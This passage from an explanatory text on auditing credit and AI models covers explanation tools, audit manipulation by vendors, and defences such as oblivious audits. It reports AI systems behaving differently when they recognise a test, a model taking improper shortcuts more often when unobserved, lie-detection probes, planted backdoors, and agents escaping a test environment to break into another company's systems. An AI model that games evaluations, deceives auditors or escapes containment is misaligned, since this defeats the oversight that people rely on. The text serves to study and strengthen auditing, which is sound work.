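But the lender's rule treats the car and the home loan the same way, and either one would have got Alice approved. The car has more influence only because more applicants own a car than have a home loan. If just 5% owned cars, the same calculation would name the home loan as the main reason, even though Alice and the rule hadn't changed. Auditors who report Shapley values should therefore state which population they used.

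A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample of these sets. The best-known tool is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), one of the two methods that researchers have studied most in credit scoring.

### Testing the tools on credit models

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test such tools on credit models. The results are in Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The researchers built the models from US credit bureau records, and some of the models used all 652 inputs. They selected 3,000 applicants with a high predicted risk of default, treated them as refused, and had each tool identify the four inputs most responsible for each refusal. Five companies and the researchers supplied nine sets of answers.

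In one test, the researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. In another, they improved the four inputs and checked whether the model would approve the original applicant. They also ran both tests with four inputs picked at random.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic model | Applicants approved after improvement, complex models |
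|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that most raised predicted risk | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the complex models. Its results ranged from 20% to 42% of neighbours approved, so the worst LIME tool did worse than random selection. SHAP tools that ranked inputs by the size of their effect and ignored its direction did worse than the other SHAP tools. A tool that ignores direction can report something in an applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her.

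Even with the best tool, improving the four inputs got only 15% of refused applicants approved. Some were probably far from the approval threshold, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, each has only a small effect. Such an applicant could receive four accurate reasons from a lender, act on all of them, and still be refused.

The tools also disagreed with each other. On the complex models, two tools that used SHAP to rank inputs by how much they raised predicted risk shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Some of the disagreement was superficial, since one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, the average for the SHAP tools rose to about 2.3.

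Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so Blattner and colleagues could compare the tools only with each other and with simple benchmarks. Their models had also undergone less testing and revision than a lender's would. In *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022), Blattner told Stanford's business school magazine that the team was "cautiously optimistic", but warned against picking a tool off the shelf and hoping it works. The neighbour test requires only inputs and outputs, so the lender can run it on its own shadow-run applications.

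### Reconstructing SCHUFA's score from donated reports

Tramèr and colleagues could choose their queries, but OpenSCHUFA, the campaign that collected SCHUFA reports, couldn't submit invented profiles and had to work with the reports people donated. The campaign led to more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA for personal data, but only about one donated report for every ten requests, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018).

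The journalists who analysed the reports found that scores tended to be higher for women, older people and those who had moved less often, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They also learned that SCHUFA had produced four versions of its score since 1997. In one case, two versions of a score differed by up to 10%, and some of SCHUFA's clients were still using the older one, according to AlgorithmWatch. A person's chance of getting a phone contract could therefore depend on which version the phone company had bought.

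The campaign didn't recover the scoring formula, and 2,000 such reports probably couldn't have revealed it. Older people may score higher because of their age, or because they have had accounts for longer and move less. An auditor who could submit the same record with two different ages would settle this in two queries. SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers.

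### When explanations mislead

Bauer and colleagues note that people often present explanation methods as a way to make credit scoring more transparent. The evidence that they do so is mixed, even when the auditor fully controls the inputs.

The explanation for a model's decisions depends on the tool used to produce it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The explanation tools SHAP and LIME produced lists of the ten most important inputs that had eight in common but ranked them differently. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 means identical order, and a correlation that high could easily have arisen by chance. A lender that gives only the top few reasons for a decision could give different ones depending on its software.

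The explanation can also change when the analyst runs the same tool again. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods highly unstable when applied to a neural network. If several tools agree, the explanation is less likely to be a quirk of one method. But *XALIGN* (2026), which compared tools on German credit data, cautions that agreement doesn't prove the explanation correct.

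Lenders may add another source of error by having a language model turn the results into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main factors in a decision, including whether each raised or lowered the risk. In a case they checked, the model described three factors as raising the applicant's risk, although they lowered it in the calculation. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the lender should still check each letter against the figures.

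An accurate explanation can also hide discrimination. Suppose a model requires an income of $33,000 from applicants in group 1 and $38,000 from otherwise identical applicants in group 2. A lender tells a woman in group 2 who earns $35,000 that she would have qualified with another $3,000. This is true, but she would also have qualified if she had belonged to group 1. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect on the decision, although one that changes it is evidence that race did have an effect.

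A dishonest developer can even make explanations look innocent. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial combinations of details that rarely occur in real applications. Pratama and Tseng point out that a developer can exploit this, for example by having the model detect such queries and answer them differently.

### Scoring a reconstruction

The best reply to these objections is that the auditor can test a reconstruction by its predictions. The auditor writes down the inferred rules precisely enough for someone else to apply them, and then stops adjusting them. They use the rules to predict the model's decisions on a new random sample of applications, and only then run those applications through the model.

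The share of correct predictions isn't enough by itself. If the model approves 62% of applicants, someone who always predicts approval will be right 62% of the time. A fairer score is

(a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

where a is the reconstruction's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always guessing the more common decision. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. The results for 1,000 new applications might look like this:

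| Applicants | Number | Reconstruction correct | Guessing correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 900 | 97% | 64% | 0.92 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 67% | 60% | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 94% | 62% | 0.84 |

The overall accuracy of 94% has a margin of error of only 1.5 points. But the margin for self-employed people is 9 points, so the reconstruction may be no better than guessing for them.

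Predicting the model's decisions on ordinary applications is also a fairly easy test. If the model uses age, a reconstruction that uses years at the same address will often still predict correctly, because the two tend to rise together. The auditor should therefore change one input at a time and predict whether the decision will change. Tramèr and colleagues similarly tested their copies on realistic cases and on random combinations of inputs. After 1,112 queries, their copy of the neural network matched 98% of the original's answers on realistic cases but only 94% on random ones.

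Most small edits don't affect the decision, so a reconstruction that always predicts "no change" might be right 95% of the time. The auditor should therefore report what share of the actual changes the reconstruction predicted, and what share of its predicted changes occurred. Some edits should change the applicant's group, or details that signal it. In the example with two income requirements, a reconstruction that ignored group would wrongly predict no change when the auditor switched the group of any applicant earning between $33,000 and $38,000.

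If the reconstruction also passed the edited cases, the auditor could use the results in the table to tell the lender which rules its model seems to follow for employees. For self-employed applicants, the auditor should report that the rules are still unknown and either run more queries or have loan officers decide their applications.

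## Detecting answers altered for the audit

Approval gaps, matched pairs and reconstructed rules are useful only if the model treats the auditor's cases like anyone else's. A lender that runs the model on its own computers can make sure of this, but a regulator that sends queries to a vendor can't. A vendor that knows which queries are the auditor's can give different answers from those ordinary users get, which is called audit manipulation.

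*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from advertising. Meta's Ad Library is a search tool meant to help regulators and researchers find fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the terms Japanese regulators were searching for and removed the scam advertisements those searches would find, which made the results look cleaner than the platform was. Other mismatches between what an auditor is shown and the real system may be accidental. For example, Facebook once gave researchers data with errors that undermined published work. The auditor needs to detect both kinds of mismatch.

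### How few answers matter

Take the earlier sample of 400 applicants from each group, with an approval gap of 7 points and a tolerance of 5. One changed decision moves a group's approval rate by 1/400, so the smallest number of altered answers that would turn this fail into a pass is

(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group = (0.07 − 0.05) × 400 = 8

That is 1% of the 800 answers. If the sample had 720 applicants from one group and 80 from the other, two altered answers could be enough, which is a good reason to sample the groups equally. A larger sample raises the number of answers that a provider would have to alter, but not the percentage.

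### Manipulation-proof auditing

Yan and Zhang considered a provider that answers the audit truthfully and replaces the model afterwards. They assumed that the new model must give the same answers on the audited cases, since the auditor can resubmit those at any time. They also assumed that the auditor knows what class of model the provider uses, such as linear models or decision trees of a certain depth.

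The auditor then considers every model in that class that agrees with all the answers so far. An audit is manipulation-proof if the largest and smallest approval gaps among these models differ by less than a chosen amount, because replacing one with another could not then change the gap by more than that. For a linear model, a few hundred well-chosen queries fix the cut-off so precisely that the remaining models are nearly identical.

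*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* proves that this advantage disappears if the class can fit any data. Count the gap as positive when it favours group 1 and negative when it favours group 2, so that it can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. After any audit, the range of gaps still possible is

2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited)

The proof compares two extreme models that both give the recorded answers on the audited cases. For everyone else, one approves all of group 1 and refuses all of group 2, and the other does the reverse. A class that can fit any data contains both models, whatever the recorded answers were. The audited cases contribute equally to each model's gap between the groups, so the two gaps differ only because of the people the auditor didn't check.

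Suppose there are 5,000 applicants in each group, and the auditor checks 1,000 from each and finds approval rates of 62% and 55%. The first extreme model approves 4,620 people in group 1 and 550 in group 2, a gap of 81.4 points. The second has a gap of 78.6 points the other way. The range is therefore 160 points, matching the formula (2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6). The range depends only on how many people the auditor checked in each group, so choosing cases cleverly narrows it no more than drawing the same number at random.

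A random sample still estimates the gap of the model that answered it, with the usual margin of error. The theorem concerns what the provider could run next. Its extremes are limits rather than forecasts, since a lender that approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other would not escape notice for long.

Knowing the model class lets an auditor use one answer to infer how the model must treat other applicants. If a linear model counts income in an applicant's favour and approves someone earning $40,000, it must also approve an otherwise identical person earning $45,000. A model with enough capacity can approve the first and reject the second. Capacity here means the ability to fit arbitrary answers, and researchers measure it by assigning answers with coin tosses and seeing how closely the best model in the class can match them. An auditor who knows nothing about the class can infer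 no more than if the class could fit any set of answers.

Real models have limited capacity, so the paper also tested four common types on three datasets, with audits covering 10% of each. The higher a model's capacity, the more the gap could change. Linear models left little room for change on the two larger datasets, but on the third, which had records of only 395 students, even they could fit the data well enough to become harder to audit. Tree-based models reached the maximum capacity on two of the three datasets. A provider would also lose little accuracy by choosing a type of model that is hard to audit. Godinot's draft thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, puts the loss below 1% in ten of twelve combinations of model type and dataset.

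Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much wider a provider could make the gap after even the best possible audit. For a provider that can use any model consistent with the recorded answers, the increase is at least

(N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

B is the number of cases the auditor checks. N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, meaning refused applicants in the favoured group and approved applicants in the other. In the example, N is 1,900 + 2,750 = 4,650. With 2,000 checks, the gap could grow by at least 53 points. The bound reaches zero only when the auditor checks 4,650 people, nearly half of all applicants, and they would have to be the same people counted in N.

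In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller increases than their formula gives, because these models can't fit everything. Choosing cases near the approval cut-off also left less room for change than choosing them at random. So the random-sampling theorem doesn't rule out targeted queries for simpler models. For a flexible model, though, the auditor needs evidence beyond the audit answers.

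### Cases the auditor can already answer

Cases with known correct answers can provide evidence that a provider altered its answers. If a provider alters decisions to close a gap, some of the altered decisions will probably be wrong, and the error rate may rise above a competent model's.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) shows that this works only if the auditor keeps the cases private. If the auditor used a public dataset, such as the German credit records that appear in many research papers, the provider would have the same records and could work out which answers the auditor would find plausible. As long as some set of answers was both plausible and within the tolerance, the provider could return it without giving the auditor grounds for suspicion.

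With private cases, the chance of detection depends on how unequal the auditor's reference answers are between groups and how many errors the auditor will tolerate. If the reference answers have no gap between groups, altering decisions to remove a gap tends to bring them closer to the reference, so the auditor detects nothing. If the reference answers do have a gap, removing it moves the decisions away from the reference, and an auditor with a strict enough error limit will detect the change.

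However, the error limit can't be lower than the error rate that honest models can achieve. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. Altered answers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. The researchers then set the error limit at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. When the task was to recognise a smile, the gap that a provider could hide shrank to zero. In the other three settings, a provider could still hide some of the gap even in the largest audits, because honest models also made many mistakes.

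Predicting repayment, like predicting employment, is harder than recognising a smile, because people lose jobs and fall ill for reasons that don't appear in their applications. A lender auditing a vendor should therefore include cases that its written policy settles, such as applicants just over the debt limit. An honest model should get nearly all of these right, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. These cases won't reveal altered answers that still follow the policy.

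### Comparing with answers that ordinary users received

A more direct check compares the system's answers in the audit with its answers outside it. The auditor collects decisions from real applicants, or obtains them through the vendor's ordinary service, and includes the same applications in the audit. If the provider is honest, the two sets of answers should match.

Suppose the provider has altered 5% of its answers to the audit, and the auditor has independently verified answers for 60 of the cases. Each has a 95% chance of being unaltered, so the chance of at least one mismatch is

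1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 = 95%

This is the rule of three applied to altered answers instead of errors (3/60 = 5%). The provider must not be able to tell which cases the auditor can verify. Godinot and colleagues allow for imperfect secrecy by multiplying the share of altered answers by q, the chance that a verified case looks like any other. If q is 0.8, the chance of a mismatch falls to 91%, and the auditor needs 74 verified answers to get back to 95%.

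Altering 5% of answers is a lot. With equal groups, it would take 10 points off the measured gap. Smaller alterations are harder to catch:

| Reduction in the measured gap | Answers altered | Chance of a mismatch with 60 verified answers | Verified answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 4 points | 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 2 points | 1% | 45% | 299 |

The lender needs to reduce its 7-point gap by only 2 points, as in the last row. An auditor with 60 verified answers would miss that reduction more than half the time.

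A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. The vendor may have updated its model between the two answers, or the applicant may have misremembered her income. SCHUFA's clients were using different versions of its score at the same time, so two unaltered answers about the same person could differ. Before calling a mismatch manipulation, the auditor should confirm the applicant's details and the model version, then submit the case again through both channels.

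The auditor can make selective answering harder by sending queries one at a time, in the same form as ordinary applications. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that selective answering is easier for a provider that receives every query before answering any. A regulator who announces an audit and sends all the queries in one large file loses this protection.

### Hiding which cases count

In an oblivious audit, the provider knows that an audit is taking place but not which of its answers the auditor will read. Godinot and colleagues propose a procedure with these steps:

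1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions. It sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the stored table, which would expose any later change.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those decisions by private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in a database without revealing which one.
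4. The auditor calculates the approval gap from the retrieved decisions and compares it with the tolerance.

Private information retrieval works because some forms of encryption allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted 1 for the wanted entry and an encrypted 0 for every other entry. The provider multiplies each entry by its encrypted number and adds the results, without being able to read the encrypted values. Entries multiplied by 0 add nothing, so the sum is the wanted entry in encrypted form, which only the auditor can decrypt. The model never has to run on encrypted data, which would be much slower. One retrieval from a table of 128 KiB, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions, took roughly a millisecond.

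The researchers tested the idea on credit card customers, using 13,500 candidate cases and reading 6,750 of them. The model had a gap of 2.8 points between men and women, and they set the tolerance at half that. A provider would have to alter at least 38 answers to pass an ordinary audit and an estimated 152 to pass the oblivious audit. With 50 verified cases and q at 0.8, the chance of detection rose from 20% to 36%.

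The increase is fourfold because the provider can't predict which cases the auditor will draw, so it must alter answers across a set twice as large and remove the whole gap instead of half. Only removing the whole gap raises the *share* of answers altered, which detection depends on. Altering 152 answers would be enough for the provider to pass with high probability, but this isn't a proven minimum. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of failing the audit might alter only about 75, and the chance of detection would fall back to about 20%.

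Results varied widely between datasets. In a set of criminal justice records with an original racial gap of 16 points, 50 verified cases raised detection from 68% to 90%. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, detection stayed below 3%. Godinot and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. The provider still knows the full candidate set and could alter answers throughout it. Auditors would also learn little about how the provider treats real applicants if the set doesn't resemble them.

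### Language models that recognise a test

A language model can give unrepresentative answers even if the vendor does nothing to alter them. Tests often contain odd details or unusually neat dilemmas, and a model may recognize from these that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It occurred in Vohra and Ravikiran's name tests, although some of their questions suggested the answer.

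Test recognition can weaken an audit, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model either way, the news site Transformer reported. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

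An auditor can't assume that a model's answers will show whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of six models. More than 93.9% contained no sign that the model had classified the situation as a test, even though its internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. An auditor with only black-box access can't read that activity.

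If a model recognises that it is being audited but behaves as it otherwise would, the audit is unharmed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that developers should report how recognition affects behaviour, not just how often it occurs. By Anthropic's measure, which uses the model's internals, recognition influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the company gave little indication of whether behaviour got better or worse, or by how much.

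In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an audit that is recognisable as one could make a newer model seem several times better behaved than it is.

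A lender can run the same check on a language model that assesses applications. The lender submits 500 real applications twice, once with a sentence identifying them as a test, and applies McNemar's test to the applications that received different decisions. If the sentence changes the results, the lender shouldn't trust any test that the model could recognise. If it doesn't, the lender has only limited reassurance, because the model may have taken both versions for tests.

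Telling the model that the applications are real won't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being evaluated when their instructions said they were in real use. They seem to have recognized the tests from the wording of the test cases.

### Testing on real traffic

Inputs from real users work better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as models in live use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

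The forecasts were useful but sometimes far off. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, OpenAI correctly predicted from the replays whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% from a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In the worst case, OpenAI forecast 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't reproduce the live environment, including the tools the model could use. Outside auditors rarely have a company's private conversations, but OpenAI found that a public collection of chats also gave informative, though weaker, forecasts.

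An auditor can check how realistic a test is by comparing how often the model says it is being tested, during the test and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for a model called Beam on real prompts and on most of its developers' safety tests. The exception was a test of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, where the developers expected Beam to remark on what the user was doing. The comparison with ordinary use is essential because a model that takes everything for a test will have a high rate even if it can't tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for the ability to tell them apart, therefore includes 333 transcripts from real use alongside 413 from tests. Comparing what models say will still miss any suspicion they don't state.

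In the lender's shadow run, the live feed contains no sign that the model's decisions won't count. The auditor should add the matched pairs and other constructed cases to that feed a few at a time, in the same format and with complete supporting documents. If the model can look things up, an invented detail could reveal the test, such as an employer with no entry in a company register. Cases made by changing real applications as little as possible avoid most of these clues.

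## When inputs and outputs are not enough

Even if a model treats the auditor's cases like anyone else's, the auditor may not learn everything they want to know from its answers. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much of the system an auditor should be able to see.

### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues first point out that the number of possible inputs is vast. Suppose someone has altered the lender's model so that it approves anyone who asks for exactly $13,370 and reports an income of exactly $41,206. With loans up to $50,000 and incomes up to $100,000, there are five billion combinations of whole-dollar amounts, and an auditor is very unlikely to try that one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant faults that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

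White-box access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find such a fault, but it makes searching for weaknesses more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input move the score most. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by searching this way on open models, whose weights they could see, and then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

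A black-box auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. Suppose the lender's model approves people whose debts are 50% of income, but a separate filter enforces the 45% limit and rejects them. The audit finds no errors, and the fault appears only when the lender changes the filter. Cen and Alur count end-to-end testing as an advantage, since it measures what applicants experience and the auditor doesn't need to understand the parts. They are right about the lender's current decisions, but someone who wants to know whether the system will still work after a change needs to see the parts.

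Casper and colleagues add that the auditor's choice of inputs shapes the result. Random checks largely solve this problem for claims about typical applicants, but not for situations missing from the audit pool. The auditor may also struggle to explain a failure, because black-box explanation tools are unreliable. Helping the developer fix the failure may be hard too, since the developer can retrain the model on the cases it got wrong but this may leave the underlying problem in place.

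Examining a model's internal state can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples in which the model doesn't do this. If an auditor can't tell conservative users from liberal ones even by examining the model's internal state, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently.

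### The case for black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the finished model. They conclude that only the finished model shows how the system behaves. For example, when the social media platform X published the design of its recommendation system, readers learned that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, but they couldn't work out exactly how the system would behave.

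Black-box tests are also easy to repeat. To test a company's human recruiters the same way, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them applications to judge, and the recruiters could easily hide their real preferences. An AI system's answers can also differ from its behaviour in practice, since a vendor can alter them and a language model may detect the test and answer differently. Cen and Alur's argument that the answers are guaranteed to match is therefore too strong, though they do list manipulation among the problems that still need work.

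Cen and Alur also concede that black-box audits can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need further access. They would start with queries and add access when a particular claim requires it, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. Casper and colleagues worry that black-box audits will become the norm and give the public false confidence. When they wrote in 2024, every outside audit of a leading model that they knew of had been essentially black-box.

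Google claimed in 2021 that "there will always be better methods" than access to source code, and this claim went further than either side. It may often be true of code, because a learned model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. But it isn't an argument against seeing the weights, the training data or the developer's own test results. It may not always be true even of code, since someone reading the code on Equifax's live server might have spotted the test code that produced the wrong scores.

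How much access auditors get may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's rules on hiring tools call for statistically significant audits without specifying the hypothesis to test. An employer benefits from releasing as little data as possible if auditors presume that its tool complies until the data show otherwise, but has a reason to release more if they presume that it doesn't comply.

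Outside investigators sometimes don't get even black-box access. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

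### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of access with that of two other things an auditor might ask for, which were more queries and more computing power. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose an audit task for which they know the right answers.
2. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. The probe receives queries and the model's responses, and returns a verdict or an estimate.
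3. They vary how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets and how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, it has. The number of parameters stands for computing power.
4. They train the probe 64 times for each combination and measure its performance on new cases.
5. They look for different combinations that perform equally well. If 1,000 queries without internal access do as well as 100 with it, the auditor can trade one for the other.

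A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the researchers gave the probe only the model's final answers. They next added the scores or probabilities behind those answers, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

#### Estimating a fairness gap

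For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. They made the gap between the two groups vary widely across the classifiers. The probe had to estimate a classifier's gap, which corresponds to the lender's approval gap, using between 4 and 100 queries.

Increasing the number of queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Making the probe larger reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

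The benefit of computing power depends partly on the experiment's design. The probe had to learn from examples how to turn responses into a gap, while the lender's auditor can subtract one approval rate from the other. The finding about queries is more useful to the lender. Scores can still reduce the number of queries needed in some audits, as they did in some of the sequential tests by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, but an auditor who can run thousands of applications has little need to examine hidden layers to measure an approval gap.

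#### Detecting a substituted answer

For the second task, the researchers simulated a developer that receives one input but returns the model's response to a different one. For example, a vendor whose model refuses an applicant might find a similar applicant the model approves and report that approval instead. The researchers chose substitutes that the model had classified with about the same confidence as the original, so that the false answer would look plausible. They used 1,500 small classifiers and tested the probe on classifiers that had not been used to train it.

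When the probe was given only decisions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, because a false approval looks exactly like a real one. Making the probe larger or training it on 1,400 queries per classifier instead of 1 didn't help. On average, adding scores raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details about the applicant that later layers have lost. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even an auditor with all this access would often be wrong about a single answer.

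More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but only when the probe could see more than decisions. Larger probes rarely helped.

A developer who chose substitutes less carefully would be easier to catch. In a separate test, the researchers picked the nearest applicant with the opposite decision, regardless of the model's confidence. These substitutes were usually close to the cut-off, so their scores were near zero on the model's raw scale, and the scores alone were enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

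Despite this result, auditors with black-box access may still be able to detect altered answers. The probe judged each response alone, while a real auditor can compare the vendor's answers with those ordinary users received. An auditor might also notice that the vendor approved one applicant and refused an otherwise identical person with a higher income. But an auditor with only one decision and nothing to compare it with can't tell whether it is genuine.

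#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

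These are the average AUROC scores across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe could see | 100 training examples | 560 training examples | 3,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

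With access to one hidden layer, 100 examples were more useful than 3,000 without it. Access to more layers added little, so a developer that won't open the whole model could still give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

How well extra data made up for limited access depended on the model. For Mistral's model, 3,000 examples with word probabilities scored higher (0.88) than 100 examples with one hidden layer (0.85). For Alibaba's Qwen model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.98, so the extra data fell well short of replacing the hidden layer. A regulator that set an access requirement after testing one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

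The probes did much worse on other kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose, changed their usual answer under similar pressure, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 examples, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more examples could make the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive rather than lying in general.

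A lender's language model might report that it checked a payslip it never opened. A detector trained on false statements about cities may miss that lie even if the auditor has full access to the model, so the auditor would also need examples of that kind of lie.

Goyal and colleagues chose only three tasks, two of them with tiny artificial models, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. But they cite other evidence suggesting that access to more than inputs and outputs helps auditors detect deception. In one exercise, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

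### A bias that never reaches a decision

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* describes a model that passed a matched-pair test but processed the names differently internally. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.83, so the decisions showed no sign of bias.

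The researchers then compared the model's internal states for the two versions of each application. The average difference grew through most of the model's 48 layers and nearly disappeared in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they used a technique called steering, adding a multiple of the difference to the model's internal state while it assessed applicants with white names. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all of 32 approvals into refusals. Steering the other way, towards the model's internal state for white names, turned few refusals of Black applicants into approvals.

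The same approach worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but there it mainly affected applicants with Black names. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent and didn't give reliable results.

These results show that the models distinguish the names and that a strong enough signal can change a decision. They are weaker evidence of a hidden prejudice, because at a multiple of 40 the signal is forty times the average difference that a real change of name produces. As a check, the researchers repeated the test with differences between names from the same racial group, and these had much less effect. But those differences were also smaller, so the same multiple produced a weaker signal.

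Whether this is a failure depends on what the auditor is testing. The lender's plan defines failures by inputs and outputs, and the model passed by that standard. Only the model's decisions affect applicants. A loan officer can know which names are common in which groups and still treat everyone the same, and a language model may need that knowledge for legitimate tasks. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* leaves open whether developers should try to remove that knowledge.

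The best argument for taking the internal difference seriously is that new instructions could bring it out. The researchers had another language model rewrite the underwriting instructions to lower approvals for Black names while leaving those for white names roughly unchanged. None of the resulting instructions mentioned race. They ran the search four times and tested the best instructions from each run on 500 new pairs:

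| Run | Instructions mention names | Approved, white names | Approved, Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | No | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | No | 19.6% | 17.8% |

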